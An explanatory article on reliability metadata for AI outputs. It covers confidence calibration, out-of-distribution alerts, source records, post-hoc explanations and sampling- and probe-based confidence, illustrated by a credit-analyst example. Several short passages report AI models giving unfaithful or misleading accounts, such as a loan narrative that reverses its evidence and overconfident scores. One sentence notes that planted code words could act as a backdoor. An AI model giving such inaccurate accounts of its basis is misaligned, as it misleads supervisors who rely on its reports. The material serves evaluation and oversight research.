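# Reliability metadata for AI outputs: confidence scores, out-of-distribution alerts, source records and uncertainty indicators

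## What reliability metadata is and how its accuracy is measured

Reliability metadata is structured information that an AI system attaches to an output to help determine whether to rely on it. It can include a score for how likely the answer is to be correct, an alert that the input is unusual, a record of the answer's sources, and marks on doubtful passages. The usual reader is a supervisor, a person who reviews the system's outputs or is accountable for how they are used. Software can also use the same metadata to withhold an answer.

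The following example is invented. A credit analyst asks an assistant built on a large language model for a fund's concentration limit, the largest share of its money that the fund may place with one borrower. The assistant replies: "The fund may invest at most 10% of its net assets in the debt of any one issuer. The manager has 90 days to correct a breach." With the reply comes this record:

| Field | Value |
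|---|---|
| Answer | 10% of net assets per issuer |
| Confidence | 0.90 |
| Input alert | false |
| Source 1 | Prospectus, page 41, second paragraph |
| Source 2 | Supplement to the prospectus, page 3, first paragraph |
| Unsupported | "The manager has 90 days to correct a breach." |

The confidence score is a number from 0 to 1 meant as the probability that the answer, here the 10% figure, is correct. About nine in ten of the answers that this assistant scores 0.90 should therefore be right. Showing that the scores are inaccurate takes a long run of checked answers, because a single wrong answer is consistent with a score of 0.90.

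The input alert describes the question rather than the answer. "False" means that a detector did not find this input to be different from the data the developers used to train or test the system. An input that does differ from that data is out-of-distribution (OOD). A system can still answer a routine question wrongly or a strange one correctly, so the alert and the score need separate fields. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a list of questions for checking a hiring system against the EU's AI Act, treats a low confidence score and an applicant outside the target population as separate reasons for a system to withhold its output.

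The two source entries form the source record. Each links a claim to a document and a locator, the exact place in that document. The analyst now knows where to look, but the entries alone don't show whether the paragraph on page 41 establishes the 10% figure (support) or whether the model would have answered differently without it (influence). The last field means that neither cited passage establishes the 90-day sentence, which may still be true because the prospectus could state the period elsewhere, such as on page 60. None of the fields is a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of why the model gave an output, produced after that output.

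Parts of such a record already exist. The audit system in *Automated Population-Level Audit Assurance via AI-Based Document Intelligence* (2026) stores a confidence score beside every value it extracts from a customer statement, so that auditors can set thresholds for what to examine. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) proposes rating each output on its risk, its fit with policy and its fit with the evidence. In *Model Routing as a Trust Problem*, Schmalbach (2026) reviewed the documentation of eight AI platforms and serving tools in April 2026 and found that several return fragments, such as citations or traces of a web search, but none returns a portable record of how the system produced a given answer. Most published documentation takes the form of a model card, which describes the model as a whole and not individual answers.

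### Who produces each signal

Reliability metadata can come from the model itself, from software that calculates a score, or from a separate checker, so two records that both show 0.90 may have been produced differently. In the simplest case, the model writes "90%" in its answer (stated confidence), hedges its wording, or tags its own sentence as doubtful. Software can instead calculate a score from the model's internals, such as the probability the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word), or from how often the same answer comes back when the question is repeated. A separate checker is a second program that examines the input or the output, such as a detector for unusual inputs or a tool that compares a sentence with its cited passage. Checkers can produce confidence scores too. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues,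 2026) tested a model used only to predict, from a question and a proposed answer, whether another model had answered correctly.

Access and cost often decide which method is used to get a confidence score. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, note that several commercial interfaces do not return token probabilities. In their tests, reading these probabilities where they were available added nothing to the cost of a classification. Asking the model to state a score raised the cost to 1.7 times that of the label alone, and drawing four repeated answers raised it to four times.

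Different ways of producing a confidence score can give very different results for the same answers. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports figures for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model that got 15.7% of the questions right on a hard ten-choice exam. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.497 for token probabilities and 0.783 for stated confidence. The model's low accuracy makes this an extreme case, but in general a score means little to a supervisor who doesn't know how it was produced, because a good track record for one kind of score does not carry over to another.

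### Confidence in one answer, uncertainty over all answers

"Confidence" and "uncertainty" can refer to different quantities, although people use them as opposites. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines confidence as a score s(x, a) that estimates the probability that a particular answer a to a question x is correct. Uncertainty, u(x), depends on the model's whole spread of possible answers to x and need not lie between 0 and 1.

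Suppose software asks the model the analyst's question many times. In one case, 60% of the replies give a limit of 10% and the other 40% give 15%. In another case, 60% give 10% and the rest are split equally among eight other figures. A confidence score based on answer frequency is 0.60 in both cases. Entropy, a standard measure of spread (−Σ p log₂ p, where p is each answer's share), is 0.97 bits in the first case and 2.17 bits in the second. The first pattern might result from an old and a new prospectus giving different limits, and the second from the model guessing.

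Neither number shows why the model is unsure. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) separates ambiguity in the request from missing knowledge, because the remedies differ. If "concentration limit" could mean the limit per issuer or per industry, the assistant should ask which one the analyst wants. If the model lacks a fact, it should look it up or pass the question to a person.

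A measurement of uncertainty also depends on what was held fixed. Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, trace variation to the wording of the prompt, the random choice of tokens during generation, and the reader's interpretation of the result. Repeating one prompt a hundred times captures only the variation from token choice, so the answers may all agree and still change when the analyst rephrases the question.

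### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be accurate in two senses. Calibration is agreement between confidence and frequency. With c for the score and y for the outcome (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if it is wrong), a calibrated score satisfies

P(y = 1 | c = p) = p

for every value p that the score takes. Discrimination is how well the score ranks correct answers above wrong ones.

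The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts N answers into M bins by their scores, takes the gap between the share correct and the mean score in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers nₘ:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

The expected calibration error (ECE) depends on the choice of bins. Suppose 45 of 50 answers scored 0.81 are right, and 40 of 50 scored 0.89 are right, so the higher-scored group is less accurate. A single bin from 0.80 to 0.90 has a mean score of 0.85 and an accuracy of 85%, so the ECE is zero. Splitting the bin at 0.85 raises the ECE to 0.09, because each group's score differs from its accuracy by 0.09.

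The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between score and outcome, and lower is better:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

If an answer has a true probability q of being correct and the system reports p, the expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on p, so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when the system reports the true probability, p = q. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

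For discrimination the usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one correct and one incorrect answer at random and bet that the correct one has the higher score. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, with a tie counting as half:

AUROC = P(c⁺ > c⁻) + ½ P(c⁺ = c⁻)

where c⁺ is the score of the correct answer and c⁻ that of the incorrect one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means no better than a coin toss. Ties are no rarity with stated scores. Across a whole dataset of film-review sentences, Merdjanovska and colleagues got only eight distinct values from the model Qwen3-32B.

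Suppose the analyst's bank checks 100 answers that the assistant scored 0.90 and finds that 72 are right. The gap is 18 points, and the Brier score is 0.72 × 0.10² + 0.28 × 0.90² = 0.234. If the assistant had scored every answer 0.72 instead, the gap would be zero and the Brier score would fall to 0.2016. The difference, 0.0324, is 0.18², the (p − q)² term. But the scores still would not help the analyst find the 28 errors, because all 100 answers would have the same score.

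The constant score can't separate answers that are more likely to be right from those that are less likely, as two other ways of scoring the same 100 answers show. Suppose a score divides them into a group of 60, of which 54 are right, and a group of 40, of which 18 are right.

| Scores on the same 100 answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 for all | 0.18 | 0.234 | 0.50 |
| 0.72 for all | 0 | 0.202 | 0.50 |
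| 0.90 for the 60, 0.45 for the 40 | 0 | 0.153 | 0.77 |
| 0.99 for the 60, 0.70 for the 40 | 0.15 | 0.183 | 0.77 |

Inflating the scores, as in the last row, does not change the AUROC because the order stays the same. The ECE does not distinguish the second row from the third. Both faults affect the Brier score, which Lin and colleagues decompose into a term for miscalibration, minus a term for how well the scores separate easy cases from hard ones, plus a term fixed by the overall rate of correct answers. A single Brier score therefore does not show which fault is present. The pattern in the last row also occurs in practice. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found models whose scores separated right from wrong answers well across classification and question-answering tasks, while their ECE stayed high.

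Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) argue in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that ranking is less useful than calibration in deployment. That is right when someone acts on the score itself, for instance by accepting every answer above 0.95 without reading it. It seems wrong for a supervisor who has time to recheck 40 answers out of 100. In both of the last two rows, the 40 low-scored answers contain 22 of the 28 errors, while 40 answers picked at random would contain about 11.

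All of these measures require judging whether each answer is correct. This is simple for a percentage in a prospectus, but a two-page credit memo can be partly right, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list defining correctness for open-ended text as an unsolved problem. A small sample also limits precision. With 100 answers checked, the 72% in the example has a margin of about nine points either way, so the bank can be sure that 0.90 is too high but not by how much. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also looked through developers' public reports for nine model families, including those for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results. An organization that wants to know what a score of 0.90 means for its own questions will probably have to check a sample itself.

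### Retrieval and distribution shift

Retrieval means fetching documents for the model to read before or while it answers. Typically, software splits the documents into passages and indexes them. When a user asks a question, the software searches for the passages that match it best and gives them to the model along with the question. The model then writes its answer from those passages and from what it absorbed in training, and the procedure doesn't force it to keep the two separate. Retrieval makes a source record possible, since the software can log which passages it fetched. It also adds a source of error, because if the search returns last year's prospectus, the model can accurately report an outdated limit. As Schmalbach points out, such an answer depends on the retrieval settings as well as on the material, and in some products the model decides whether to search. Hu and colleagues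 argue that retrieval reduces false statements but leaves the model's internal confidence miscalibrated, because the model cannot distinguish what it knows from what it has just read.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to build and test a system and the data it receives in use. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, give the example of a self-driving car trained on the roads of San Francisco and then used in a snowy Boston winter. They stress that good calibration in the laboratory does not guarantee good calibration on data that differ meaningfully from the training data. Corrections to a score can fail in the same way. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), one method with strong calibration on familiar data did worse than the raw token probabilities after a move between mathematics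 tasks. For the credit analyst, shift could be a new kind of fund whose documents look unlike anything in the test set, which an input alert might catch. It could also be a regulator's new rule on how funds must compute net assets. The alert would then stay at "false" because the question would read the same, even though the correct answer had changed.

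## How reliability signals differ from post-hoc explanations

A supervisor can ask why a model gave an output, how likely the output is to be right, and what it is based on. People often treat these as one question, but disproving each answer would take different evidence.

| Question | Kind of information | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the model give this output? | Post-hoc explanation | The output stays the same after someone removes the factors named in the explanation |
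| How likely is it to be right? | Confidence score | Among many checked outputs with that score, the share that is right differs from the score |
| What does it rest on? | Source record | The passage is not at the cited place, or does not establish the claim |

An analyst working alone can refute a source record by opening the cited document. Refuting a post-hoc explanation requires changing the input and rerunning the model, which most supervisors cannot do. Whether a cited source influenced the answer is also a matter of explanation, because it concerns why the model gave that answer rather than what the document says.

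An explanation can be true even when the answer is wrong. Suppose, in the credit analyst's case, that page 3 of the supplement raises the fund's limit from 10% to 15%. Asked for its reasons, the assistant writes: "The prospectus caps exposure to any one issuer at 10% of net assets to keep the fund diversified, and the supplement leaves that cap in place." The sentence is fluent and gives a sensible purpose for the limit, and only its last clause is false. An engineer might then find that deleting the 10% figure from page 41 changes the answer. That would correctly explain why the model answered 10%, but the answer would still be wrong. One wrong answer doesn't refute the score of 0.90 either, but the analyst can find the mistake in a minute by opening page 3.

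### Attributions and written rationales

A feature attribution gives each part of the input, such as a word or an applicant's income, a number that measures how far it moved the output. The simplest method, leave-one-out, deletes one word, runs the model again and records the fall in the probability of the original answer. It works badly when two words carry the same evidence. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) gives an example in which removing one of two redundant cues lowers the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), from 4.5 to 2.8, a large loss of evidence, while the probability falls only from 0.989 to 0.943. Two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, therefore delete many combinations of words. LIME fits a simple weighted sum to the results. SHAP gives each word its average effect across the combinations of other words that could accompany it.

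A model-written rationale gives reasons for the model's answer, but it may justify the answer without describing how the model reached it, and readers easily miss the difference. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Nine of them thought its responses at least partly explained how it had reached its answers. Three others, all with a good knowledge of language models, rejected this idea outright. One participant treated a citation as an explanation, assuming that the information had come from the cited source.

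Researchers call an explanation plausible if it looks right to people and faithful if it matches what the model did. Delaunay cites several audits in which rationales were plausible but not faithful.

### An audit of scores and attributions on the same models

Delaunay tested seven typed decision models. Such models take an input and a question with a fixed list of answers, and return a probability for each answer without writing any text. The first was Jev, from the company TypeSafe AI, and the seven tested are openly available models with the same interface. Each response also contains a field called "confidence", which a programmer could easily take for the probability that the answer is correct.

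The field turned out to be a fixed rescaling of the highest probability. Ollama, the program that ran the models, computes it as

c = (p_max − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

where K is the number of permitted answers. For probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043, the field shows 0.844. A slightly earlier release of Ollama used a formula based on entropy, which gives 0.632 for the same three numbers. Neither value is a probability of being correct, and neither adds anything to the probabilities themselves. The field can also mislead when later software merges answers. If a model returns 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, and the software combines the last two into one class, that class has a probability of 0.60, but the confidence field still shows 0.10.

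The probabilities held up better, at least in the larger models. Delaunay needed only the probabilities and an answer key to measure this. On a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another, the model Tev1-4B had an expected calibration error of 0.029. Its error was 0.030 on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts such as shared words. The error of the smaller model, Tev1-0.8B, rose from 0.037 on the standard test to 0.189 on HANS.

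Knowing the correct answers doesn't help test an attribution, so Delaunay deleted the words that each method ranked highest and measured how far the predicted probability fell. On 100 inputs, deleting SHAP's top words lowered it by 0.48 to 0.60 on average, depending on the model, and SHAP clearly beat leave-one-out. An invented emergency note about a stroke patient shows why. The note mentions both a drooping face and slurred speech, so deleting any one word changed the probability by less than 0.01, and leave-one-out put "glasses" among the five most important words. SHAP, computed on log-odds, ranked "droop", "slurred" and "sudden" first.

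In the same audit, about 55% of leave-one-out's top words on Tev1-0.8B were clinically relevant, compared with about 48% of SHAP's, but leave-one-out did worse on the deletion test of faithfulness. A doctor who judged the two lists by eye might well have preferred the less faithful one because it looked more plausible.

Deletion tests also have a weakness, because a note with missing words is no longer a normal note. Delaunay therefore also built 300 cases in which he knew the reason for the decision in advance. Each pairs a routine clinical note with a rule in the question. In one case, the note describes a minor sunburn and contains the word "saffron", and the rule is to classify any note with that word as an emergency. Models with at least three billion parameters followed such rules in 85% to 96% of cases. When one code word triggered the rule, at least 95% of the words each method picked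 out were correct. When any one of several code words was enough, the figure was about 65% for leave-one-out and between 49% and 74% for LIME, but at least 97% for SHAP.

A correct list of words can still leave out the logic that connects them. SHAP gives two code words equal credit whether the rule requires both or either. Delaunay gave the attributions to four other models and asked them to predict Tev1-0.8B's decisions in 55 cases. The largest, Gemma4-31B, was right 80% of the time with or without the attributions. When he added whether each pair of words was redundant or jointly necessary, its accuracy rose to 98%. Only two of the four models improved much, and no people took part, so the result only hints at how much a human reader would gain.

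The sunburn case also shows what an attribution can add to a score. The benchmark counts "emergency" as correct because the model followed the rule, and the models often gave such answers a probability above 0.95. A calibration test against that answer key would reveal no problem, but the attribution shows that a medically meaningless word determined the answer. Delaunay warns that if an attacker could write to the question field, the same rule-following would work as a backdoor.

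### A narrative that contradicted its own evidence

Lists of signed numbers are hard to read, so some developers have a language model turn them into a paragraph of prose. Pratama and Tseng (2026) built such a system for consumer loans in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*. Five machine-learning models jointly predict the probability of default. SHAP and LIME then score the applicant's features, and Phi-2, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, turns the main factors into a short narrative. Pratama and Tseng prompted Phi-2 to translate the factors it received and not to infer others.

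Pratama and Tseng checked one narrative against the attributions behind it. The applicant was 34, rented a home, earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The predicted probability of default was 94%.

| Factor | Attribution | Role in the narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | +0.330 (raises risk) | Absent |
| Renting | Positive (raises risk) | Raises risk |
| Venture purpose | −0.072 (lowers risk) | Raises risk |
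| Income | −0.057 (lowers risk) | Raises risk |
| Age | −0.009 (lowers risk) | Raises risk |

The narrative read well enough to pass a casual review, but three of its four checkable claims had the wrong direction. It also left out the loan amount, which had by far the largest effect and which a loan officer would probably have noticed first.

Pratama and Tseng suggest that the language model relied on general beliefs about credit, such as that venture loans are risky, when the attributions indicated the opposite. The attributions were not fully reliable either. The overall SHAP and LIME rankings shared eight of their ten most important features but in a different order, and LIME's top feature ranked eleventh under SHAP. Across applicants, income raised the predicted risk about as often as it lowered it. The 94% also warrants some caution, because the system's calibration error was 0.117,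 more than twice the 0.05 limit Pratama and Tseng had set.

This single audited case used one prompt and a very small language model, so it does not establish a failure rate and is weak evidence about stronger models. It does show that restricting the prompt does not guarantee a faithful narrative. Pratama and Tseng propose three automatic checks on the finished text: that every factor in it was in the supplied list, that each factor's direction matches the list, and that the largest factor appears. These checks would have blocked the narrative, but they would not show that the attributions were faithful to the model or that the applicant was likely to default.

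Attributions can also be correct about the model and still mislead the applicant. A previous default ranked sixteenth of seventeen features in this system because the lender's loan grade already accounted for it. An explanation based on the attributions would omit the default, even though it affected the decision through the grade.

### Effects on people's reliance

An explanation might still be useful if it helped people notice wrong answers. In the main experiment by Kim and colleagues, 308 people answered eight hard questions, each with two possible answers, with help from an AI system that was wrong half the time. The system's answer came alone, with an explanation, with links to sources, or with both. The last column of the table below averages each row's accuracy when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

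| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Participants' own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations increased people's agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers but reduced it with wrong ones. Agreement with wrong answers was high throughout, partly because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people in a pilot got wrong. The source links were also real and mostly accurate, which is not true of every system.

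The best choice depends on how often the system is right. If it were right 90% of the time and people behaved as they did in this study, their accuracy would be about 74% with both explanations and sources, and 69% with sources alone. Explanations also helped people reject wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves. For example, one included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then gave Brazil's population as 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves.

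*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations with probabilities. Participants picked the missing panel in visual puzzles with help from an AI system that was wrong on four puzzles out of ten. When it was wrong, people who saw a model-written explanation found the correct answer 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for people who saw the system's probability for each option. The difference across the conditions was not statistically significant (p = .055), with only 20 people in each. The explanations and probabilities also came from different models, so even a significant result would not have isolated the effect of the format.

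The order reversed on logic questions from the American law school admission test. Recovery from wrong answers was 47.5% with model-written explanations and 35.0% with probabilities, and overall accuracy was 72.5% and 47.0%. Cohen and colleagues report a significant difference in recovery across conditions, but they print exactly the same test result for overall accuracy, which may be a copying error. One likely reason for the reversal is that ChatGPT-5, which produced the probabilities, often gave very high ones to wrong answers, so readers got little warning. Readers can also check a verbal argument about a verbal puzzle step by step.

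A smaller study by the same team, with 27 people, separated the effect of the answer from that of the explanation. Participants solved a visual puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer but did not improve further after the explanation, when it was 48.8%. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed after the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation.

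### The dispute over whether explanations are necessary

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone needs to know why a system gave an output before relying on it. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. *Grounds for trust* (2019) applied this view to computer simulations, and Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extended it to machine learning under the name computational reliabilism. On this account, a doctor may accept an AI system's recommended dose because the system is reliable, even if nobody can say how it arrived at that dose.

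Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, sets out two further arguments against requiring explanations before replying to that view. Alex London pointed out that medicine has long used treatments without knowing why they work, and that choosing an explainable but less accurate system can harm patients. Maya Krishnan argued that discrimination can be detected without explanations, by comparing outcome statistics for different groups. Reliability here also means more than a good test result. A program that predicts criminality from faces would not count as reliable even if it scored well, because experts know that facial structure is not a reliable sign of criminality.

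Buijsman's main reply is that outcomes matter but depend on more than the system's accuracy. In high-risk uses a person usually makes the final decision, and people often misuse accurate advice. In one experiment he cites, on spotting deceptive hotel reviews, the AI system was 86% accurate, but people scored 55.5% without it and 53.9% with it because they usually kept their own answer when the two disagreed. In another, recruiters with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort. Explanations might help people judge when to follow the system. They would also let someone who receives a bad decision challenge its reasoning, and help developers correct the cause of an error. He adds that people have a claim to understand decisions about their own lives even when the outcomes would be the same.

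This reply's weak point is that today's explanations seldom deliver these benefits. Buijsman concedes that attributions have brought little or no improvement in most experiments, although he cites a few in which explanations designed to make checking easier did reduce overreliance. He therefore proposes giving unexplainable systems roles in which a person can explain the final decision without referring to the system, such as suggesting which tests a doctor should order. He does not ask for a ban on them.

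Reliabilists have also revised their position. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) apply the standard of reliability to the person and the system together. They count the joint error rate, calibrated confidence scores, user training and audits after deployment as evidence of reliability. This largely answers Buijsman's point about misused advice, since a team that ignores good advice will have a poor joint record. They also cite a review of more than 100 studies in which people working with AI did not, on average, do better than the better of the two working alone. Neither explanations nor displays of confidence reliably changed that.

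The remaining disagreement is partly about different questions. Buijsman says explicitly that he is asking when it is right to use a system on people, not when someone has good reason to believe its output. A bank with an excellent track record may have good reason to believe that an applicant will default. But if the bank has her income wrong, that record doesn't give her anything specific to dispute.

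### What each kind of information can do

A confidence score can rank outputs so that a supervisor with limited time knows which to check first. An explanation has no such scale, and a persuasive one can accompany any answer, right or wrong. Unlike a score, though, a faithful explanation can reveal that a right answer had a bad basis, such as a code word in a medical note, and can give a rejected applicant the reason for the decision, which they can then contest.

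A source record differs from both because the supervisor can use it without trusting the model. Once the analyst has read the current limit in the prospectus and the supplement, she has her own grounds for the figure, and how the model arrived at it no longer matters for her memo. This is close to what Buijsman wants from a decision that a person can explain. But a source record can only provide such grounds when a document can settle the question, and no document can settle whether a particular applicant will repay a loan.

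Buijsman describes an arrangement at a health insurer in which an AI system scores each claim and the company automatically pays those above a threshold, with regular checks on the system's accuracy. An employee assesses every other claim without seeing any AI advice. The automatic payments need only a reliable score, since nobody contests receiving the money, and anyone whose claim is rejected can get the reasons from the employee who decided.

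## Confidence computed from token probabilities, repeated answers and internal activations

The insurer's automatic payments depend entirely on a confidence score, so how software computes that score matters. Software can use token probabilities, agreement among repeated answers, or the model's activations, which are the numbers its layers compute while processing text.

### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. The probability of a whole answer with tokens y₁ to y_T, given the question x, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

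p(y | x) = Πₜ p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The calculation is simpler for multiple-choice questions. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) uses the probability of the most likely option as the confidence score.

Longer answers tend to have lower products because each added token multiplies the product by a number below 1. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a four-token answer scores 0.66 and a 20-token answer scores 0.12, even if the longer answer only adds a restatement of the question. The usual remedy is the geometric mean, exp((1/T) Σₜ ln pₜ), which is 0.9 for both. But the mean can stay high even when the one token that matters has a low probability. Suppose the credit analyst's assistant writes a 20-token sentence about the concentration limit, with a probability of 0.5 for the token "10" and 0.99 for each of the other 19. The geometric mean is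 0.96, while the plain product is 0.41.

Differences in wording are harder to correct for. A model that would always give the limit as 10% might still split its probability between wordings, with 0.5 on "10%", 0.3 on "ten per cent" and 0.2 on "one tenth". Each wording then gets a low score even though all three mean the same thing. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes this as mixing variation in language with uncertainty about meaning.

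The P(True) method avoids both problems. The software shows the model the question and the model's own answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and uses the probability of the token that stands for "true" as the confidence score. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) does this by requesting the 20 most likely tokens and converting the log-probability of the "true" option into an ordinary probability. The method requires one more short call, and its weakness is that it relies on the same model that made a mistake to detect it.

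### The effect of preference training

A model is first trained to predict the next token of existing text. Developers usually measure its error by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. Like the Brier score, this is a proper scoring rule, so it favors accurate probabilities. Developers then often train the model further on human preferences, so that it writes answers people rate highly. A high rating doesn't require accurate token probabilities, so there was reason to expect this further training to worsen calibration.

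*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) summarizes the early findings. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues found that token probabilities could be well calibrated on some multiple-choice tasks. In 2023 Tian and colleagues found that, in preference-trained models, the confidence a model writes could be better calibrated than its token probabilities. Neither finding has become a general rule. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that the written scores of such models remain overconfident under simple prompts. For Gemma-3-4B, the small model whose two scores differed widely on a hard exam, the token probabilities were less overconfident than the written scores. These comparisons also don't isolate the effect of preference training, because the models differ in many other ways.

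Reasoning before answering can change how token probability relates to correctness. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) studied Qwen3, a family of open models in which the same model can answer with or without a written chain of reasoning. Althoubi fitted a formula that combined six signals to predict whether an answer was correct. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the answer's log-probability had a weight of +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with reasoning on, so a higher probability counted against the answer when the model reasoned. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the weight was negative in both modes. Althoubi's explanation is that the chain of reasoning has already settled the answer before the model writes it, so the probabilities of the last tokens reflect how firmly it was settled, not whether it was right. The weights measure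 what token probability adds to the other five signals, which can differ from how well it ranks answers alone.

### Agreement among sampled answers

Self-consistency needs only the model's text output. The software asks the same question k times, with random token choice switched on, and counts how often each answer appears. If the most common answer appears n times, its confidence score is n/k.

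Counting works for numbers and option letters, but free text first needs sorting by meaning. Semantic entropy does this with a second model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another. Two answers go into the same cluster only if each follows from the other. The test has to run in both directions because "at most 10%" implies "at most 15%", while the reverse does not hold. The score is the entropy of the clusters:

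SE = −Σ p_c ln p_c

where p_c is the share of answers in cluster c. Suppose that ten answers to the analyst's question fall into three meanings: seven give 10%, two give 15% and one gives 20%. Then

SE = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 ≈ 0.80 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when it is calculated with natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits. With ten samples, the score ranges from 0 nats, when all agree, to ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats, when all differ. The score measures uncertainty about the question, so converting it into a confidence score requires a set of checked answers.

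The original version of semantic entropy weights each cluster by the token probabilities of its answers, so *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) classes it as needing access to the model's internals. The version in the example only counts answers and therefore doesn't need that access. Long outputs require much more computation. *Reverse Probing* (2026) adapted semantic entropy to clinical summaries by prompting a model to explain each sentence ten times, which would take 300 generations for a 30-sentence summary.

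### Errors that repeat

Suppose the supplement has raised the fund's limit to 15%, but the assistant answers 10% all ten times. The answers form one cluster with p = 1, so the semantic entropy is zero (since ln 1 = 0) and the self-consistency score is 10/10. Ten correct answers would have produced the same scores, and drawing a hundred samples would not reveal the error if the model kept giving the same figure.

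*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls a wrong answer a self-consistent error when 15 further samples all have the same meaning. Althoubi reports that in this study, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for errors that varied between samples, but only 0.46, slightly worse than chance, for self-consistent errors. Althoubi also reports that larger models made at least as many self-consistent errors as smaller ones.

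Popular misconceptions can lead a model to give the same wrong answer repeatedly. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a test of questions that people often get wrong. The mean was 0.060 for correct answers and 0.115 for incorrect ones, and the AUROC was 0.58. The scores were coarse because there were only five samples per question, but more samples would not have revealed misconceptions that the model repeats every time.

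Commercial models can also give the same wrong answer repeatedly. Althoubi cites a 2026 study by Ding that tested GPT-4.1 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options. When more than 80% of the model's samples agreed, the answer was still wrong 48% of the time. Some of that agreement came from the position of the options, since shuffling them cut the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%. The 48% is a rough figure because members of a graduate course submitted the runs without recording the exact model version.

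Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike. Althoubi measured the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem, drawn at random, coincide. For a problem with n wrong answers, of which nₐ give the particular answer a, it is

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Turning on reasoning raised the average in all ten comparisons, which covered two sizes of Qwen3 and five tests. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the smaller model's average rose from 0.38 to 0.51. Agreement still ranked its answers to those problems well, with an AUROC of 0.952 without reasoning and 0.918 with it. Agreement remains useful partly because reasoning also makes the model wrong less often.

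### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict from a model's activations whether an answer is correct. It can in principle catch an error the model repeats, because its training data include answers labeled as wrong.

*LUMOS* (2026) sets out a typical procedure. For every training question, the developers take one correct and one incorrect answer. They run each through the model with the question and record the activations at the last token, which form a list of numbers h for each layer. For each layer they fit a logistic regression,

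p̂ = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where the weights w and the constant b are the values that best separate correct from incorrect answers. They keep the layer whose probe has the highest AUROC on a separate set of questions. After that, scoring a new answer takes a single weighted sum, at almost no cost. But the method requires labeled answers and access to the activations, which in practice means an open model or the provider's cooperation.

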